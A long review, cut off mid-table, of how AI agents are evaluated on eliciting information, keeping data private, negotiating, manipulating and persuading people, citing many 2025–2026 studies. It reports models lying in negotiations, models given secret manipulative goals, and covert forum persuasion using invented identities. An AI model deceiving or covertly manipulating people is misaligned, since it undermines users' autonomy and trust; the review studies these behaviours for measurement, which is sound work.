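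The banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about 700 documents on products and procedures, which they have to search while talking to the customer. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a success rate of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. Sierra later reported 37.4% and 20.6% for GPT-5.5. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max now leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a corrected version of the test in August.

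Models still have plenty of room to improve on the banking test, but it hardly separates the top three. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the test has 97 tasks, so the gap between first and third place amounts to less than one task. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its overall index in the version that compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, so the absence of those two models from the top three doesn't necessarily mean they did badly.

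A low banking score is also weak evidence that a model is bad at finding out what customers need, because much of the difficulty lies in applying complicated rules. Each task draws on 18.6 documents on average, and the best models at launch completed only about 40% of the tasks even when the testers gave them the right documents. The original retail test had a similar problem. In 55% of GPT-4o's failures, it got details of an action wrong or gave the customer wrong information, often after misreading the database.

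CAR-bench comes closer to testing elicitation, because it reports separate scores for disambiguation tasks, in which the agent has to work out what an unclear request means. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three trials on 80% of the basic tasks but only 46% of the disambiguation tasks. For GPT-5, the figures were 66% and 36%. An agent can sometimes work out what a request means by looking something up, so these scores don't measure only how well it asks questions.

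*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces another successor, UI-TAU Bench, in which agents ask their questions through a form. The agent writes code for an interface, the user enters what they need, and the agent acts on those entries. The score again depends on the final database. This resembles slot filling, except that the agent now has to work out which blanks the form should contain.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

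A failure in τ-bench can come from a poor question, a misread rule or a faulty lookup. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied the narrower question of what happens when a model receives a request a little at a time. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool use, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into pieces called shards.

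In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. A model given all the facts at once can work out that the pile grows by 12 an hour, so Jay needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts in later messages. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will answer three hours.

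GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the user had no shards left. On questions with a right answer, the tested model could therefore make several attempts, but only one when it received the complete instruction.

Despite the extra attempts, all 15 models did worse, losing on average 39% of the score they got with complete instructions. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on programming and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The rewording explains little of the drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the shards in a single list.

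The models became much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. The 90th percentile, a model's performance at its best, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. A user could therefore make the same request in two conversations and get a good answer in one and a bad answer in the other.

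Laban and Hayashi propose four causes: the models answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions; rely too heavily on those first answers; pay too little attention to the middle of the conversation; and write long replies that introduce further assumptions. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, lost about as much performance as the other models.

A further experiment supports the idea that early mistakes keep affecting later answers. When the user repeated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. But it scored 90.9% when given the same facts in a list at the start of a new conversation, so something in the earlier conversation was still misleading the model.

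People don't divide a request into its smallest parts and send one per message, and Laban and Hayashi accept that the method can seem "unrealistic and adversarial". They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 31 instructions split into two to eight shards, and both models became unreliable with as few as two. The problem therefore doesn't depend on splitting requests into tiny pieces, though this was shown only for two related models.

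Eisenstein and colleagues also object that real people often begin with only a vague idea of their goals, preferences and limits, whereas the simulated user always has a complete request and eventually reveals all of it. Laban and Hayashi argue that this makes their test easier than real life, so the true drop is probably larger. That is plausible for a user who forgets to mention something important. But a real user can also correct a bad assumption as soon as they see it, and a premature answer may help them work out what they want.

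The experiment is also a limited test of how well models elicit information, because a model that never asks a question still receives the shards. It better tests whether models wait for enough information before answering and revise their answers when more arrives. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the strongest are Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, so the 39% figure should not be applied to the flagship models of autumn 2026.

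### Simulated customers and real ones

Most of these tests depend on simulated users, which are fairly simple to build. In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the customer, using a prompt that contains an identity, a goal and sometimes a mood. The customer with the water bottle, for instance, is in debt, sad and "very brief". On each turn, GPT-4 reads the conversation and writes the customer's next message, until it ends the exchange. It has no access to the agent's database lookups.

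In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent each time. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, as high as 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, against 29% for people, and used polite phrases in 49%, against 15.3%. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers together at the start, so the agent had less to ask for. This is a particular problem for tests of elicitation, because an agent that is poor at asking questions can look competent when the customer volunteers everything.

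More capable models did not consistently imitate customers better. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behaviour became more human-like, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

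In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of that size between two agents tested with different simulators would therefore be weak evidence that one was better.

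The human comparison used 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on five simulated runs per task. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% on average, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. The differences were larger at some difficulty levels, and they went in both directions. Tasks that the agent never completed with a simulated customer had a 30.8% success rate with people, while tasks that it completed in 60% of simulated runs had a rate of 39.0%.

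Chance may explain part of the first difference. An agent can fail five times in a row on a task it would sometimes complete, and choosing tasks that scored zero picks out such cases. Chance can't easily explain why the 60% tasks fell to 39.0%, which is below the average for the whole set.

The average also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

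Seshadri and colleagues also judged who was to blame in 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. These labels are useful for finding errors in a test, but they may be too generous to the agent. If a customer leaves out an important detail that the agent could have asked for, the agent is partly to blame for not asking.

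In both studies, people played customers with goals the researchers had written, so the results can't answer Eisenstein and colleagues' objection about people who don't yet know what they want. The participants also had no money at stake, which may have made them more patient or more careless than real customers.

The human ratings are a separate reason to doubt the database check. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. But customers are not always the better judges, since they may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. A useful test needs both measures and a record of why their results differ.

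Simulators still let researchers compare many agents under the same conditions at low cost. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

### Facts that should stay private

A good assistant obtains the facts it needs and passes on the facts the customer needs, but it also has to withhold some facts. The garden centre's records may include other customers' addresses, and the banking documents in τ-Knowledge cover internal procedures, such as how to verify a caller's identity. An agent needs to use those procedures, but reading them out could help an impostor pass the check.

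The original τ-bench score does not penalise such leaks. It checks whether the agent's messages contain the required figures, but not what else they contain. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent that outputs all the data passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Both rates are slightly higher than those for the agent that does nothing, so the test slightly rewards indiscriminate disclosure.

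A better test would label each fact by who needs it and who may know it. It could then report the share of needed facts that the agent disclosed and the share of confidential facts that it leaked. If the garden centre's assistant has four facts that the customer needs and six that it must keep private, the first rate would be calculated out of four and the second out of six.

| | Needed facts disclosed | Confidential facts leaked |
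|---|---|---|
| Tells everything | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Says nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Chooses what to tell | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

An assistant that tells everything comes first if the tester counts only useful disclosures, and one that says nothing ties for first if the tester counts only leaks. Subtracting the leak rate from the disclosure rate gives both a score of zero and the third assistant 75%. This combined score can still mislead because it treats every fact as equally important. Leaking a customer's address is much worse than omitting the height of a hedge, so testers should report the two rates separately and give serious leaks more weight.

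The right choice also depends on who is listening. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) cites SOTOPIA-ToM as a study of how agents manage information in group exchanges. The paper's own bomb-defusal game has no secrets, but it includes a failure called omission, in which an agent tells a fact to a teammate who doesn't need it and never tells the one who does. In a shop, the same mistake could leave a customer without their delivery date and give their address to a stranger. A test that counts only how many facts an agent states would miss both problems.

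## What counts as social influence

*Social Influence Dialogue Systems* (Chawla, Shi and colleagues, 2022) defines social influence by a change in the other person. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend the change, so people can influence each other by accident, and even a determined attempt to persuade someone isn't influence if that person doesn't change. A conversation meant to share information, by contrast, succeeds when the right facts get across.

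| Case | Intent to change the person | Attempt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor states the risk of an operation, and the patient cancels it | Not necessarily | Perhaps only to inform | A changed decision |
| A seller argues for a product, and the customer doesn't buy it | Yes | Yes | None |
| A buyer bargains for a lower price, and the seller agrees but still thinks the item is worth more | Yes | Yes | A changed act, with no change of opinion |
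| A chatbot answers a question, and the user's view shifts although nobody asked for that | None by the user or developer | Unclear | A changed opinion |

The doctor influences the patient without persuading them, as long as the doctor has no preference about the operation. The same words would be persuasion if the doctor wanted the patient to cancel, so a transcript alone can't always show which happened.

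If sales are the only measure, the seller's attempt had no effect, but the customer may still have left with a better opinion of the product.

The definition includes behaviour, so changing what the seller does counts as influence if the seller would otherwise have held out for more. The same condition excludes the customers who would have bought hornbeam anyway. The doctor's patient may also have decided to cancel before the appointment, in which case the doctor did not influence that decision.

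Chatbots are the hardest case. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people that varied the detail and confidence of AI answers. Beliefs changed most when the answers were detailed and expressed medium confidence. A developer who adjusts a chatbot's style for other reasons might therefore also change how much it influences users' beliefs.

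Whether the chatbot itself intends the change depends on what intent means for a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a proposal that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A chatbot would meet this standard if it planned how to persuade the user, but not if it added statistics to every answer by default. An evaluator who sees only the replies may be unable to tell which it is doing.

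Chawla and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying dialogue systems by their goals, and their category covers systems whose goal is to influence their partner. This is a sensible way to collect datasets, but an evaluator who tested only such systems would miss the chatbot in the table.

### Persuasion, negotiation and counselling

Persuasion, negotiation and counselling are all forms of social influence, but they have different goals and so need different measures. A persuader wants someone to adopt an opinion or perform an act, so the measure is a change in their opinion or behaviour. A negotiator wants good terms, so the measure is the value of the deal. A counsellor wants the client to feel better or overcome a problem, so the measure is the client's state, such as their distress or, in the survey's example, their weight after therapy.

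Someone can be good at persuading people and still counsel them badly. One dataset in the survey covers motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing. A counsellor who talked a client into a plan the client didn't really want would have succeeded at persuasion but wouldn't have helped the client.

The buyer in the table got a better price from a seller who still disagreed about the item's value. Chawla and colleagues' description of negotiation as an attempt to change the other side's perspective and reach common ground is therefore too narrow. They recommend measures that fit this case better, namely the quality of the language, the outcome, and how the partner feels about the exchange. They argue that a negotiation may have failed, however low the price, if the seller ends up hating the buyer.

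### What a negotiator can win

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, measured negotiation with exercises adapted from MBA courses. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. If a deal is worth u₁ and u₂ to the two sides and their fallbacks are worth b₁ and b₂, then the joint gain, or "total pie", is

P = (u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂)

and the first side's share is (u₁ − b₁) / P.

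Suppose a landscaper wants 50 hornbeams from a garden centre. The landscaper could buy them elsewhere for £600, and the garden centre could sell them to someone else for £400. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain, the pie, is always £200. At £450, the landscaper gains £150, or 75% of the pie, and the garden centre gains £50. Haggling over the price only changes the split. But if early delivery is worth £80 to the landscaper and costs the garden centre £30, agreeing on it raises the pie to £250. Negotiators can also shrink the pie, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) counts the value that agents destroy by delaying or by accepting deals worse than walking away.

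In a study by Zhu and colleagues, trained business-school students negotiated with GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the value being divided over 68 sessions. It did significantly better than the students both on its own and with extra software that tracked the negotiation and planned each round. In a job negotiation with several issues, GPT-5 with the extra software took 46.2% over 40 sessions, but the students' lead was not statistically significant.

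These results show that GPT-5 can compete with trained students, but they don't show that it is better at negotiating price than at making trade-offs across issues. The students had received coaching on multi-issue negotiation just before the job exercise. In the property sale, GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its advantage may have come from the role. Shares also don't measure the total value of a deal, and 46% of a large total can be worth more than 60% of a small one.

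Zhu and colleagues measured joint gain with another job-offer exercise, in which 23 pairs of students achieved on average 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, compared with 80.0% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 75.4% for two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the extra software, no model did significantly worse than the students. These results are good evidence that some models can find deals that suit both sides, but weaker evidence that they can influence people, because each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

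When different models negotiated with each other, model judges also checked for lies and found lie rates of 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value, while models that the judges gave a better reputation than their opponents tended to get a smaller share. This supports the advice to measure the partner's view as well as the deal. The human sessions used only GPT-5, and the comparison between models does not include the flagship models of autumn 2026.

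### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A negotiator who invents a rival offer may get a better price by misleading the other side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, gives people facts and reasons they can examine and reject.

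This account defines manipulation by its means, but philosophers disagree about which means matter, as *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes. Some define manipulation as hidden influence, but the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Others define it as trickery that produces a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. That fits a lie about a rival offer, but a teenager who nags for a new phone need not trick anyone. Still others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which fits nagging but not deception that involves no pressure. Counting either trickery or pressure as manipulation covers more of these cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

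AI researchers often define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user doesn't know about. This definition suits experiments, because experimenters can give a model a secret objective and so know that it has one. But such an experiment would not cover a chatbot that openly tries to make users feel guilty for leaving.

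Testing for harm instead could miss manipulation that helps its target. For example, a teacher might manipulate a student into taking a course that later opens up better careers. Many people would still see something wrong with the teacher's method, and the encyclopedia reports few, if any, defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms the target. Honest persuasion can also lead to harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) therefore separates process harm, which manipulation does to a person's autonomy, from outcome harm, which can follow from either manipulation or honest persuasion.

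The choice determines which cases an evaluator counts. Suppose the garden centre's assistant falsely claims that only three hornbeams are left, and the customer leaves without buying one. An evaluator who counts manipulative means records a case, but one who counts harms does not. If the assistant instead gives honest reasons for buying a hedge, and the customer buys it and it dies, only the evaluator who counts harms records a case.

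The ban on manipulative AI in the European Union's AI Act depends on both a system's techniques and their effects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, these distort people's behaviour or aim to, and the result causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Counting a system's techniques is therefore not enough to show that the ban applies.

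### Measuring manipulation directly

*CogManip* (2026) focuses on the means of influence, covering 15 manipulation strategies in 13,000 conversations with 13 models. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both means and effects. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on topics in public policy, finance and health.

About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini, which had a secret goal, such as making them support a policy. In one version, Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics, and in the other it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

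A model judge then searched the public-policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. The second figure is more worrying for ordinary use, though not every appeal to fear is manipulative, since a graphic but accurate warning about smoking may be fair.

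Akbulut and colleagues measured effects by recording changes of opinion and acts such as signing a petition. On public policy, both versions of Gemini generally had more effect than the cards. The two versions did not differ significantly, although one used the tactics more than three times as often. In finance and health, the manipulative version had more effect on some measures of belief. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

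The study provides good evidence that the number of tactics is a poor guide to their effect. It provides weaker evidence on how much manipulation adds to honest persuasion, because Gemini had a secret goal in both versions and no group talked to a model that openly argued its case. The study also used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm, because causing real harm would have been unethical. If Gemini persuaded someone to choose a safer investment, that would count as an effect even if the choice was a good one.

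### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The people in that study talked to a model with a goal. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion. The researchers turned 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into one-sentence questions. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 or DeepSeek V3 answered. They ran each combination of question, style and model once with minimal instructions and once with an instruction to be persuasive, giving 6,000 conversations.

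Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques. To check its labels, two experts labelled 53 AI replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.85 over all labels together but 0.60 when every technique counted equally. This suggests some of the less common techniques were hard even for people to identify.

The audit found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Logical appeals were the most common, at 68.9%, followed by framing, at 34.3%. In conversations about mental health, the models relied more on emotional support, and encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall. The user's style made much less difference than the topic. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals and framing became more common, while invitations to reflect on the question almost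 disappeared.

For comparison, they labelled 372 highly rated human comments on the same Reddit posts and found at least one technique in 63.4% of them. People used logical appeals in 22.6% of comments, far less often than the models did, and used negative emotions and personal testimony more often.

The near-100% rate largely reflects how broad the list of techniques is. An assistant that recommends hornbeam because yew roots rot in wet soil has made a logical appeal, and one that tells a worried gardener "you can do this" has offered encouragement. Most people would want both. Longer replies also have more chances to include at least one technique, which may explain part of the gap between models and people. The differences between topics are more informative than the overall rate because they show what kind of influence a user is likely to encounter.

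Counting attempts does not measure their effects. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a message can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive. Their audit could not have found an effect on people, because a language model played every user. Even "attempt" may be too strong a word for some of these replies, since a technique can appear in an explanation that isn't meant to change anyone's mind.

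### Do the counts predict effects?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) compared how several existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion scored conversations with how much participants' beliefs changed. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or in the user's interest.

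Eight of the nine scores had almost no relationship with how far people moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. The comparison used the size of the change in either direction, so it included people who moved away from GPT-4o's aim. That could hide some of the effect of successful tactics, but the correlation for persuasiveness was no stronger when Shen and colleagues took direction into account.

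A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to different AI assistants and found that an assistant given a simple manipulative objective could sway decisions as effectively as one given established psychological strategies. An evaluator who looked only for those strategies could miss an equally influential assistant that didn't use them.

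Transcripts contain some information about effects. Shen and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this correlation may come from the starting rating alone, since someone who begins at 95 has little room to go up. The average error was 14 to 17 points, about as large as the average change.

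## Measuring changes of opinion

Since transcripts are such a poor guide to how far people moved, researchers usually ask the people themselves. The standard method is a randomised experiment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed it in three studies of British policy questions:

1. A participant rates their agreement with a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers take the average.
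2. A program randomly assigns the participant to a persuader, who may be a person or an AI, or to a control conversation, in which GPT-4o chats about something neutral.
3. The two sides exchange text messages for two to ten turns. Participants can leave after the second turn, but the median persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.
4. The participant rates the policy again.
5. The researchers compare the final ratings of the two groups, allowing for any difference in where they started.

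In its simplest form, the calculation in the last step is

effect = (Y_T − Y_C) − b × (X_T − X_C)

where X is a group's average rating before the conversation, Y is its average afterwards, T is the persuaded group and C is the control group. The number b is how much higher the second rating tends to be for each extra point on the first.

Suppose the policy is a ban on peat in garden compost.

| | Average before | Average after |
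|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 48 | 60 |
| Neutral conversation | 50 | 53 |

The persuaded group's ratings rose by 12 points, but the control group's rose by 3 without any persuasion. The persuaded group finished 7 points higher, which slightly underestimates the treatment effect because that group happened to start 2 points lower. If b is 0.8, the correction adds 1.6 points, and the treatment effect is 8.6. With thousands of participants, the groups start almost level, so the correction mainly reduces random error.

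An average effect of 8.6 points could mean that everyone moved by about 9 points, or that one person in ten moved by 86 points and the others did not move.

### Why the control and the starting views matter

Ratings can change for reasons other than the arguments. People reconsider when they see a question a second time, or guess what the researchers are hoping for. If an experiment recruits only opponents of a policy, some of them will have given an unusually low rating by chance, and their second rating will tend to be higher whatever happens in between. The control group shows how large these changes are. A neutral conversation is a better control than no conversation, because it also accounts for any effect of talking to a pleasant chatbot for 15 minutes.

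A randomised comparison can still be biased if the arguments lead some people to leave before the second rating. In Hackenburg and colleagues' three studies, 4–5% of participants left after being matched with a partner, and in two of the studies the rate differed between conditions. The main results still held under pessimistic assumptions about who had left.

Starting views matter because people who already agree have less room to move. Hackenburg had led a larger set of experiments a year earlier, with 76,977 people and 19 models. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found an average effect of 9.4 points, but 15.2 among people who had disagreed at the start. If opponents of the peat ban moved by 15 points and supporters by 4, the average effect would be 9.5 points in an experiment with equal numbers of each and 12.8 in one with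 80% opponents, even if the conversations were the same. Comparing effects across experiments is therefore risky unless their participants started with similar views.

### AI against experts

The 2026 studies tested whether AI could be more persuasive than people with proven skill at persuasion and a good reason to try. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

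The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debating champions. Hackenburg and colleagues found the "selected laypeople" by running a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting roughly the top tenth. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policies everyone would argue about. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

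| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

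Random laypeople earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. The other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. Selected laypeople and debaters received a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. Lack of motivation is therefore unlikely to explain why the experts lost.

The coached debaters were returning members of the elite group. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed people's opinions, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more claims that a fact-checker could test. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

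With coaching, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared each group with the AI in its own study. The drop looks like only half a point in the table because the last two rows use different AI averages. The debaters gained only about a point, so part of the fall probably reflects a slightly weaker result for the AI the second time.

No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI, though the method pulls extreme results towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

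### Better persuasion or more text?

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of 54 words, while the AI replied within a second with messages that averaged 294 words. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a constrained AI that wrote about as much as a debater and just as slowly. Under these constraints, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to an estimated 0.0, and the data were compatible with anything from the AI being 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

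The models didn't reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers adjusted it every day. If E is the length they were aiming for, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already finished, the next day's limit was

(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

For example, if the target was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next limit would be 45. This procedure matched the average message length, but not the length of each message.

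The tie suggests that most of the AI's lead over the debaters came from how much it could write. But the AI was also skilled at persuasion. At equal length and speed, it was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Its effect was still close to 10 points, about twice that of the random laypeople in the first study, who could write as much as they had time to type.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of factual claims matters more than the number of words. The constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After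 adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between AI and people.

The comparison with coached debaters fits this account less well. Coaching reportedly added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five. The constrained AI made about 12, yet it only tied with them. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or persuaded people in ways that a count of claims doesn't capture. The constraint also changed speed and length together, so we can't tell whether an AI that sent long messages slowly would have kept its lead.

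### What happens outside a text chat

The AI might lose much of this advantage in speech, though none of the studies tested this. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, far slower than people talk, so a telephone call would speed up the human persuader. It would also slow down the AI, because nobody can skim a spoken answer of 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so human persuaders may not gain much from being seen and heard.

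The experiment also restricted human persuaders in ways that ordinary text chat does not. To keep out AI-written messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers as a real canvasser can. Nor could they type while waiting for a reply. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the results don't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than someone's friend or doctor.

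A larger obstacle is getting people to listen. These participants received about £12 an hour to take part, whereas most people can close the chat when a stranger starts arguing with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives this lack of evidence more weight than the experiments. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include skills such as building relationships and capturing attention.

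The absence is some evidence against large effects on whole populations. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a single conversation, because an AI can be very persuasive and still talk to few people. A small shift in opinion would also be hard to notice among everything else that affects an election.

Controlled tests may understate how persuasive models can be elsewhere, judging by two tests of GPT-4o that Linch compares. In the first, paid raters placed its arguments, written in the style of the forum ChangeMyView, at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. In the second, researchers in Zurich secretly posted its comments on the forum itself, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. But the accounts used invented identities, including those of a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, so the comparison is a poor measure of honest persuasion, though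 perhaps a realistic one of what an unscrupulous user could achieve.

### AI against campaign videos

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how much chatbots and political campaign advertisements change people's opinions, in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. The issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

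In the first experiment, the share of people who supported the tuition policy was 20.3 percentage points higher after a conversation with an AI than in the control group, and 13.5 points higher after a 43-second campaign video. On the minimum wage, the AI argued against raising it and shifted opinion by 13.6 points. Because of a technical fault, people saw a blank page instead of the video, so Chen and colleagues took the effect of a video from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples, which gave 5.9 points. The tuition comparison is more reliable because the same experiment tested both the AI and the video.

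These effects look larger than those in the British studies, but the units are different. Chen and colleagues mostly report the share of people on one side of an issue, so someone who moves from "neutral" to "slightly agree" counts as much as someone who moves from one end of the scale to the other. On the original five-point scale, the AI's effect on tuition was 0.57 points, or about 14% of the distance between the ends, and the video's was 0.41 points, or about 10%. The AI had the larger effect on both measures, though the relative gap was smaller on the five-point scale.

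The comparison also gave the AI much more time. The median conversation in the first experiment had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. A 43-second video that achieves two thirds of the effect may well be the better choice for a campaign with an impatient audience. Part of the AI's advantage seems to come from the exchange itself. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 3.6 points more. But those conversations also took longer than reading the message.

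In their second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models and had each one argue against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on the side it argued for. The plain prompt was only an instruction to persuade, and the information prompt was an instruction to use facts and evidence.

| Model | Both prompts together | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
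|---|---|---|---|
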